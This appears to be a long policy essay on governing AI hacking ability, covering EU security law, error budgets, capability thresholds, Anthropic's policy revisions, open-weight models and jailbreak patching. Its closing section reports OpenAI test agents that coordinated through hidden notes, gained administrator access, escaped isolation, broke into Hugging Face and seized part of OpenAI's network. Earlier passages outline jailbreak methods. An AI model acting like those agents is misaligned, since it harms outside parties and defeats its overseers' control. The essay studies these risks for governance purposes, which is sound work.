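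A test before sale suits an ordinary kettle because nobody is trying to sabotage it. If the kettle connects to the internet, someone may discover a flaw years after the test and exploit it remotely, perhaps in every kettle of that model at once. Regulators who used to consider only safety therefore have to consider security too. For the same reason, the three researchers argued that regulation must shift towards maintaining products throughout their lives.

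However, many of these products outlast the software industry's usual support. A car may stay on the road for 20 years, and its manufacturer, if it still exists, would need to keep the tools and staff to patch software that old. Safety engineers also have good reasons to distrust frequent changes, since a faulty update to a car's brakes could kill someone. Lifetime maintenance therefore requires more testing, because each update to a dangerous machine needs its own tests.

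The EU's Cyber Resilience Act combines a gate with a duty to maintain the product. It covers hardware and software products that connect to another device or a network. Before selling one, the manufacturer must show that it meets a set of security requirements, including having no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but some sensitive products need an outside assessor. After the sale, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. A patch that only removes a security flaw does not usually require a new assessment, but a change to the product's intended purpose can.

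The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of its obligations, including the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities, apply from 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

Limiting the ban to known exploitable flaws makes it realistic, because no manufacturer can promise that its software has no undiscovered ones. But it also gives careless companies an advantage, since a manufacturer that searches its code thoroughly has to fix the exploitable flaws it finds before selling the product, while a rival that never looks can sell without fixing any. The Act counters this by requiring regular security tests, and how well that works depends largely on how strictly the authorities enforce the requirement.

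AI will make the ban harder to comply with. Thousands of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no known patch, and many commercial products contain open-source code. If one of these flaws is exploitable in a product, the manufacturer will have to write a fix, remove the code or stop selling the product, even if the volunteers who maintain the code don't have time to help.

The Act's reporting rules already apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability,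 and within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers file these reports through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A company that learns of an attack at noon on a Monday must therefore send its warning by noon on Tuesday and the full notification by noon on Thursday. If it takes six weeks to write a patch, the final report is due two weeks after that. The Act requires the repair "without delay", but the reporting deadlines set no time limit for it. Early reporting lets the authorities learn about attacks sooner, but it also creates a collection of reports on unpatched flaws that would be valuable to spies.

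### Error budgets

Companies that run large online services have a gate that opens and closes according to how well the service is working. It comes from site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google developed for keeping its services available. A team first sets a target, for example that the service should work 99.9 per cent of the time over any 30 days. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, a preset allowance of failure:

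30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes.

The team may release new features as often as it likes while some of the budget remains. Once failures have used it up, the team stops releasing features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. Suppose a faulty release takes the service down for 20 minutes on 8 March, and another takes it down for 25 minutes on 15 March. The total of 45 minutes exceeds the budget, so releases stop. In early April the first failure drops out of the 30-day period, the total falls to 25 minutes, and releases can resume.

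A stricter target allows much less downtime. At 99.99 per cent the budget is 4.32 minutes, and at 100 per cent it is zero, so the first failure would block all new feature releases. Teams avoid a 100 per cent target for this reason, and because users rarely notice the difference.

The budget settles an old argument between developers, who want to release new features, and the engineers who deal with the failures. Both sides agree on the budget before they know whose release it will stop. Stopping releases also gives teams time for repairs. Under an example policy published by Google, a team that has used up its budget stops all changes except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent problems. An incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget in four weeks also triggers a written review.

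An error budget for availability works because the failures are easy to measure and roughly interchangeable. Two ten-minute outages do about as much harm as one twenty-minute outage, and the service recovers from both. But a thief who copies a customer database may cause no downtime, so the theft would not count against the budget. The company also sets its own target and can loosen it if release freezes become inconvenient.

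### Why some gates obstruct repair

The exposure window gives a way to estimate what a badly designed gate costs. Take the invented company that loses $1.2 million a year because 12 flaws each stay open for two days, at $50,000 a day. If every patch also has to wait 30 days for approval, the expected harm is

12 × 32 × $50,000 = $19.2 million.

To justify the wait, the approval process would have to prevent $18 million of damage from bad patches each year. It might do so for a pacemaker or a power station, where a faulty update can do more harm than the flaw it fixes, but this is very unlikely for an ordinary website.

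Traditional Common Criteria certification and the old authorisation to operate obstructed repair because both tied approval to a description of the product at one moment. FedRAMP's new rules and the error budget mostly avoid this problem by letting ordinary security fixes through and delaying only changes that bring new risks. The Cyber Resilience Act should do the same for products already on sale, though its ban on known flaws will delay some new products. The patch-management extension to Common Criteria and the Pentagon's continuous authorisation only partly avoid the problem, since both still depend on a slow first approval.

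Approval gates that work alongside repair also depend on measurements that outsiders can observe after approval, such as how long a service was down or how quickly a company fixed a flaw. Without them, a continuous authorisation would in effect be permanent.

AI developers can borrow only so much from these gates, because the gates mainly protect a product and its users from attackers. OpenAI's Critical threshold is meant to protect everyone else from what people could do with the product. Under FedRAMP, for example, a provider that adds a new model to an approved AI service can report it as an adaptive change up to ten business days afterwards, if the model does not expose federal data to new services. The classification would be the same even if the new model were far better at hacking than the old one.

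## The case against bright lines for cyber capability, and the replies

Capability thresholds are meant to identify large jumps in hacking ability that FedRAMP's rules would not detect. But critics doubt that anyone can set a useful threshold for hacking. Anthropic, the first company to publish a threshold policy, removed hacking from it in February 2026.

### The baseline moves

In a February 2026 report, the Frontier Model Forum called it "inherently difficult" to set clear thresholds for hacking, because people keep finding new vulnerabilities and patching old ones. Thresholds also rely on terms such as "hardened" and "best practice", whose meaning changes as defences improve. The Forum found little agreement on what counts as best practice even at a given moment.

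One reply is to measure models against a fixed baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does this for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches its threshold if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists that a weapons team with only 2023's AI models would need. A company could likewise test a model's hacking ability against a fixed set of systems, patched up to a certain date. But software becomes outdated faster than biology does, and by 2026 a system last patched in 2023 has many published flaws. A model that defeats it may therefore pose little danger to anyone who installs updates.

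*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), warns that comparing new models with earlier ones can make growing danger look like acceptable progress. Suppose each new model makes attackers 10 per cent more effective than the previous one did. If the baseline moves with each release, no single increase looks significant, but after ten releases attackers are about 2.6 times as effective.

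Developers can reduce both errors by comparing each model with current defences and with what attackers could do without AI. They would have to repeat the first comparison as defences change, so each result would need an expiry date. This is inconvenient, but it hardly makes thresholds impossible.

### Defenders need the same skills

A threshold that keeps a skilled model from criminals may keep it from defenders too. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows how close criminal and defensive uses can be. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI researched its targets and wrote to them without human help. It persuaded 54 per cent of them to click on a link, about as many as human experts did, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25 per cent of phishing messages and raised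 no false alarms.

A company that withheld such a model because it wrote good phishing emails would also have withheld a good phishing filter. The filter wouldn't fully offset the harm from the emails, though, because criminals can use the model at once, while the filter helps only after email providers install it.

This objection applies mainly to banning models that cross a threshold, and companies have other options. OpenAI released Astra with its strongest hacking abilities blocked for most users and gave selected defenders fuller access. The Frontier Model Forum also describes training a model to explain security concepts while refusing to give practical instructions for an attack. These measures still hurt honest users who cannot prove who they are. But a company that wants to check its users has to decide at what level of capability to start, and a threshold sets that level.

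### Ability rises by degrees

A model just below a threshold is hardly safer than one just above it. Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for treating thresholds as yes-or-no cutoffs, when risk managers in other fields usually estimate how likely various outcomes are.

Drivers do not suddenly become dangerous at the legal alcohol limit either. The limit is useful because the police can measure alcohol and drivers know the penalty in advance. Companies can also set several limits, as Microsoft does with four levels of hacking ability, and bring in stricter measures well before the highest one. The comparison with alcohol is weakest on measurement. Unlike breath tests, which should roughly agree when repeated on the same driver, hacking tests of the same model may give different results depending on the tools and time that the evaluators allow.

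Progress is also less smooth than the objection assumes. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic had a model this good at writing exploits in April 2026, while the earlier trend predicted one in about November. A company that scheduled its safeguards by the trend would have been unprepared, so there is reason to test every new model.

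Epoch's finding also shows that a threshold can track the wrong skill. If Mythos Preview's main advance was in exploiting flaws, a threshold based only on the ability to find zero-days could have missed it.

### Tests leave out defenders

Developers often test models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these ranges may be unrealistic because nobody is defending them. In a real company, staff or monitoring software might notice the intruder.

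Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack takes ten steps and that defenders have a 10 per cent chance of noticing each one. A model that always succeeds on an undefended range would finish unnoticed about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If the model works so fast that the chance of noticing each step falls to 2 per cent, it would finish unnoticed about 82 per cent of the time. It would get the same perfect score on the undefended range in both cases.

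Other features of these tests make models look less dangerous than they are. Jackson and colleagues point out that determined attackers combine a model's output with their own tools, which evaluators might not do. It is hard to know which error is larger for a given test.

Evaluators could add defenders to their cyber ranges, but the results would apply only to defenders of similar skill. Meta instead builds the defenders' speed into its threshold. A more modest reply, which I find persuasive for early warnings, is that a company can use a test without defenders to decide when to look more closely at the defences, as long as it does not treat the score as an estimate of harm.

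### How the companies' thresholds compare

By early 2026, companies had written quite different thresholds for hacking. The table summarises thresholds collected by Jackson and colleagues and by the Frontier Model Forum, with only the highest level shown for companies that have several.

| Company | Attacker | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking | Help them find valuable new flaws and automate the exploits |
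| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Magic | An expert, or a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing | Make it at least ten times cheaper for the expert to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure, or give the student a substantial chance of breaking it |
| Meta | Mostly AI working alone | Take over a well-protected company network, exploit critical zero-days before defenders patch them, or enable fraud on a huge scale |
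| Microsoft | Someone with little skill, or a well-funded expert | Help the unskilled attacker exploit major flaws, or help the expert carry out new strategies against hardened targets |
| OpenAI | AI working alone | Build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets |

A model might help a computer science student find and exploit new flaws in popular business software but fail against hardened targets. Such a model would probably cross Amazon's threshold but not OpenAI's highest one. The two companies could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had reached a critical level.

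Many of the thresholds also depend on words such as "material", "meaningful" and "sufficient". Jackson and colleagues fear that companies will reinterpret these words as models improve. Numbers would make that harder, but few companies use them. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, uses a tenfold reduction in cost, and Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested a high rating for a model that more than doubled the speed of important hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure for unknown reasons.

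The emphasis on spectacular attacks may also distract from ordinary ones. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month. The agent scanned for weak points, collected passwords, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. A model can do serious damage without being able to defeat a fully patched network.

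### Probabilities in place of a single line

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing single cut-offs with Bayesian networks. Such a network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that show how each variable affects the next. Researchers can base it on test results, records of attacks and experts' estimates. When one of these inputs changes, software recalculates the probabilities in the rest of the network.

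The white paper applies the idea to phishing. In a much smaller version with invented numbers, an email is either expert-quality or ordinary, a filter may stop it, and an employee may open it if it arrives.

| | Expert-quality email | Ordinary email |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting past the filter | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that the employee opens it on arrival | 50% | 10% |

If 20 per cent of malicious emails are expert-quality, the chance that an employee opens any given one is

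(0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 4.8 per cent.

If a new AI model raises the share of expert-quality emails to 80 per cent, the chance rises to 16.2 per cent. If email providers then improve their filters so that only 10 per cent of expert-quality emails get through, the chance falls to 4.2 per cent, even though the model is as capable as before.

Investigators can also reason backwards from an opened email to its likely quality. In the original case, expert-quality emails make up only a fifth of all malicious emails but 83 per cent (4 ÷ 4.8) of those that employees open. This helps investigators work out which change would reduce the risk most.

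The network handles gradual progress, moving baselines and missing defenders well because its calculation can include all three. But Jackson and colleagues accept that society still has to choose how much risk is too much, and that statistics cannot supply that limit. If the limit is 10 per cent, for example, the new model exceeds it until the filters improve.

A company that wants to release its model also has more numbers to adjust. If it assumed that 20 per cent of expert-quality emails got past the original filter and that employees opened 40 per cent of those, it would calculate a risk of 6.6 per cent and stay under the limit. Both assumptions might look reasonable to an outsider. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. There is no standard way yet to turn a model's test results into probabilities.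 For now, the method is probably more useful for working out what to measure than for deciding whether to release a model.

### Anthropic's policy before version 3

Anthropic's original scaling policy grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

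The promise always had an exception, which widened over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy’s thresholds without equivalent protections.

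Anthropic's policy never set a formal threshold for hacking. Anthropic listed cyber operations, including the ability to find new chains of zero-days and to carry out large, stealthy intrusions, as a capability under "active assessment". The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless included this description in its comparison of members' thresholds on 13 February 2026, and Anthropic removed the description eleven days later.

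Anthropic did have a threshold for biology, and in May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out a serious risk. This was a cautious use of the policy, but it also exposed the problem that led to the policy's rewrite.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it moved protection against model theft by hostile states to the industry-wide list. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

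Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but removed all references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear weapons, without explaining why in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still assesses hacking, and a separate document it wrote to comply with the law sorts AI-enabled attacks into levels of risk.

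Anthropic then revised the policy four times by July, and version 3.4 still has no threshold for hacking. Even so, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing. A company can evidently restrict a dangerous model without a formal threshold. But the policy gave outsiders no rule for judging whether the restrictions were strict enough or when Anthropic should lift them.

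### Karnofsky's reasons for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who defended if-then commitments in 2024, later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0. He now thinks he and others underestimated the grey zone where a developer can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic's assessment of biological risk had by then been in that zone for more than nine months. A company that paused at the start of such a period would struggle to persuade governments to act, and its rivals would probably carry on.

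This argument is weaker for hacking. Nobody can safely test whether a model's advice leads to a working biological weapon, but an evaluator can watch a model break into a real browser on an isolated computer. The uncertainty about hacking is more about how many criminals would use the ability and how quickly defenders would respond.

Karnofsky also says the old policy distorted risk assessment. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to halt development, which would have greatly harmed the company and, in his view, brought little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, though he is not impartial.

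Karnofsky's third complaint is that the ASL-3 standard led staff to focus on a few prominent security measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's computers, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. He considers those limits a reasonable investment, but worries that the company neglected many small, routine improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

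Karnofsky had a different problem with the higher levels. He saw no way to meet them in time, because they implied protection against government-backed thieves, possibly within two years. He thought this would require a long pause or something close to it. He concluded that targets motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable.

Anthropic now publishes such targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic judged its own success, and a research project like this is easier to support than a safeguard that delays a profitable launch.

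### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky himself provides some of the best evidence for the old approach. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something much like the old policy.

Building the classifiers that block such requests was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure that partners selling access to the models used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, but the policy gave them a shared goal that the company's leaders publicly supported.

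Karnofsky is unsure whether this protection was worth the effort. He also thinks the protection came mostly from the public goal and less from the threat of a halt. If he is right, the Roadmap could have much the same effect. Anthropic's experience cannot show whether he is right, because the public goal and the threat were in place at the same time.

### The critics and GovAI's verdict

Critics reply that a threshold doesn't constrain a company that can move it when a model gets close. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why they worry. The old policy had a lower level, at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and reaching it required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had made the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that level and kept only a higher one, which Anthropic had revised again by August. There may have been good reasons for each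 change, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or avoiding it, especially when the company that benefits makes the decision.

Flexible judgement also favours whoever has money at stake. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on risk assessments partly supports the critics of bright lines. Version 3 makes it easier for staff to admit that a model is dangerous, because a pause no longer follows automatically. But the commercial pressure then shifts to the decision whether to release the model anyway.

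Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic made its commitments look firmer than they were, but he denies that it can change them at will, since this revision took about a year of effort. In his view, a company with little interest in safety would abandon a strict promise as soon as it became a burden, while a company that cared could be tied to the wrong measures. The first half of that argument may be too pessimistic, because publicly breaking a clear promise can damage a company even if nobody can enforce it.

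Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0. They feared that without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought a report that admits high risk but defends the release would cause less alarm than a pause. They became more positive after studying it more closely, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and partly because they valued the new Risk Reports.

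They concluded that being honest about constraints was better than retaining promises the company would not keep. They still wanted firmer commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of capability. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They wrote that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its rivals respond.

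### The pause of November 2026

Nine months later Anthropic did pause some releases. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company said in an investor filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

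The pause did not halt development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

Karnofsky can cite the filing as a sign that Anthropic now finds it easier to admit meeting a threshold. Critics can reply that the policy then requires little. Version 3.4 obliges Anthropic to delay development and deployment only if it has or will soon have a model above the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. That obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

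## Where patching and monitoring fall short

Fast repair may not be enough on its own, even though capability thresholds have problems. The case for it assumes that each day of delay does limited harm, that problems are detected promptly, and that a fix arrives. Any of these assumptions can fail with powerful AI models.

### Harm that no patch can undo

The invented company in the exposure-window example cut its losses from $6 million to $1.2 million a year by closing each of 12 flaws in two days instead of ten. Suppose now that the danger is a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, and that each day a flaw stays open carries a 0.1 per cent chance of one. Twelve flaws open for ten days each add up to 120 days of exposure, so the chance of a catastrophe within a year is

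1 − 0.999¹²⁰ = about 11 per cent.

If the company closes each flaw in two days, the exposure falls to 24 days and the chance to

1 − 0.999²⁴ = about 2.4 per cent.

The improvement is again nearly fivefold. But a company can lose $1.2 million every year and stay in business, while a yearly risk of 2.4 per cent grows to about 21 per cent over a decade. To get the yearly risk down to 0.1 per cent through faster repairs alone, the company would have to close every flaw within two hours. If safeguards already in place also cut the daily chance to 0.01 per cent, repairing each flaw in two days would bring the yearly risk down to about 0.24 per cent.

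Repair can limit the damage from most hacking. A hospital can restore its files from backups and a bank can reverse some payments, although nobody can retrieve stolen medical records, and an attack on a power grid could kill people. A contagious biological weapon is worse because it keeps spreading after the AI developer has blocked the prompt that helped to make it. Google can send a fix to every copy of Chrome, but the nearest equivalent for a disease is a vaccine. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines exceptionally fast, yet the first people outside trials received a fully tested one in December 2020, 11 months after the virus's genome was published.

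Biology, however, gives defenders more time before an attack. The novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues needed weeks of help from a model, whereas a hacker may need only one good answer. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rapid Response*, a paper on blocking jailbreaks soon after they appear, that quick repair may not be enough by itself if a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. But the result of reacting too late is much worse in biology. More people may also be able to attempt a biological attack, since Transformer reports a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that AI is making dangerous laboratory work accessible to novices (*AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*).

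### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can block a jailbreak only if it still controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards, choose who gets access or withdraw the model. The developer can publish a safer version, but criminals can keep the old one.

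Users can often remove a model's trained refusals too, and some models hardly have any. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

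A developer can build some protection into a model's weights by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on open-weight models of proteins, but that further training by users might undo the protection.

Publishing weights is therefore one of the few decisions in AI that a developer cannot reverse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first. If it had waited longer than necessary, it could still have published the weights later.

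### What a lag of six months buys

Open-weight models are behind the best closed models at hacking, which gives defenders some time. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its index of hacking ability. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for the leading open-weight models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

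The size of the gap depends on the test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, but trailed both at writing exploits on ExploitBench.

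The past gap also does not guarantee the next one. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If they do so at the pace Epoch measured, they should match Mythos Preview in the last months of 2026 and Astra in the spring of 2027.

Defenders who get early access to the closed models can use that time to find and fix flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to more capable models and partly to the company's better methods of steering and combining them. A small company with the same access but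 less skill would probably achieve less.

The months of warning do not help anyone whose software has not been patched. By early November, more than six months after Anthropic began giving defenders access to Mythos Preview, only 12 per cent of the open-source flaws it had reported had a known patch. That period is roughly as long as Epoch's estimated lag between closed and open models. Defenders will have stronger closed models by the time the open ones catch up, so they can keep their lead in finding flaws, but that lead is of little use without the staff to fix the flaws.

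### Fixes that come too late

A patch can also help attackers. They can compare the program before and after the change, work out what was wrong, and attack people who have not updated. Few people used to have the expertise to do this. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each attack turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

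A downloadable model can now do some of this work. On 29 October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that were public but that Mozilla had not yet sent to users, so even the most diligent users could not have installed them in time. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late, but this protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

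Some owners cannot update promptly even when a patch is ready. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI affects the security of critical infrastructure, describes operators who have to keep old equipment running continuously and have little time to test changes. If a chemical plant could stop for updates only twice a year, a flaw found at a random time would wait three months on average. At the invented rate of 0.1 per cent a day, that one flaw would carry a risk of almost 9 per cent, nearly as much as the 12 flaws that the other company left open for ten days each.

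AI models are beginning to complete simulated attacks on such plants. A version of Mythos Preview completed an attack on AISI's simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI's simulations have no active defenders, so a real plant might well be harder to attack. But its operators would have to rely on protections put in place before the attack, such as keeping the control system off the internet.

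### Can a developer patch a jailbreak like a bug?

A company that runs its own AI model has one large advantage over the maintainers of Ghost, who had to wait for website owners to install their fix. When the company improves a classifier on its own servers, it protects every user at once. If jailbreaks were otherwise like bugs, patching would work better for these models than for most software.

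Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. If a program fails to check a password, a programmer can add the check, and the same attack then fails every time. A jailbreak usually has no faulty line of code to fix. People can word a harmful request in endless ways, and retraining makes the model or classifier more likely to block some of them, but nobody knows exactly which. The repair can also inconvenience honest users. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks one reported jailbreaking technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

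In 2024 Peng and colleagues measured how well a quick repair blocks attacks that the defenders have not seen. They attacked three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a classifier that screened incoming prompts. They used six known strategies, such as writing a request in code or steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. For each strategy, they gave another language model as few as one successful example and had it write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts.

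Retraining cut the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6 per cent on average, and of new variants by 93.6 per cent. In one variant, the attacker switched to Morse code after the defence had been trained only on other ways of encoding a request. Without the imitations, about 12 per cent of all attacks still succeeded after retraining, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set. The classifier blocked hardly any more harmless prompts than before.

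These are good results, but the models and attacks are now old, and the experiment did not include attackers who studied the repaired defence to find a way around it. The researchers also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. A 93.6 per cent reduction may not stop a patient attacker. A variant that used to work half the time would now work 3.2 per cent of the time, but somebody who made 50 independent attempts would still have about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company closed the account first.

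More recent tests suggest that jailbreaks are becoming harder to find but are not disappearing. By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, the time its experts needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The extra time would deter a casual user but is unlikely to deter a determined group.

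The improvement depends on where companies put their effort. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The biological requests were easier to guard against than hacking requests because they formed a narrow category. Attackers can also automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

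Old jailbreaks can also work on new models. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* reports that 11 techniques already in the security company's catalogue worked on Claude Fable 5 within hours of its release. The count does not measure how much harm each technique would allow, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious. To guard against this problem, OpenAI tests Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

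### The break-in at Hugging Face

Developers cannot fix a problem until somebody notices it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were running as agents, which can use tools and pursue long tasks without supervision. OpenAI had isolated them from the open internet and switched off certain safeguards to measure their full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

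OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the incident and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates show how many chances the company had to stop the agents.

| 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another notes in a shared software store and used it to reach the internet | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
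| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on duty advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Blocked the known flaws and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Got back online through another flaw and found 14 exposed Hugging Face login credentials | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
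| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and made the connection with Hugging Face |

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not learn of its own part in the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

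OpenAI's repair was quick by the standards of software security. The company found an administrator-level break-in on 5 July, blocked the route, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later. OpenAI had closed one way out but had not changed the models' tendency to look for others when they could not solve a task.

OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for released products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the tests ran without it. The company has since extended such monitoring to its internal work, though it found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

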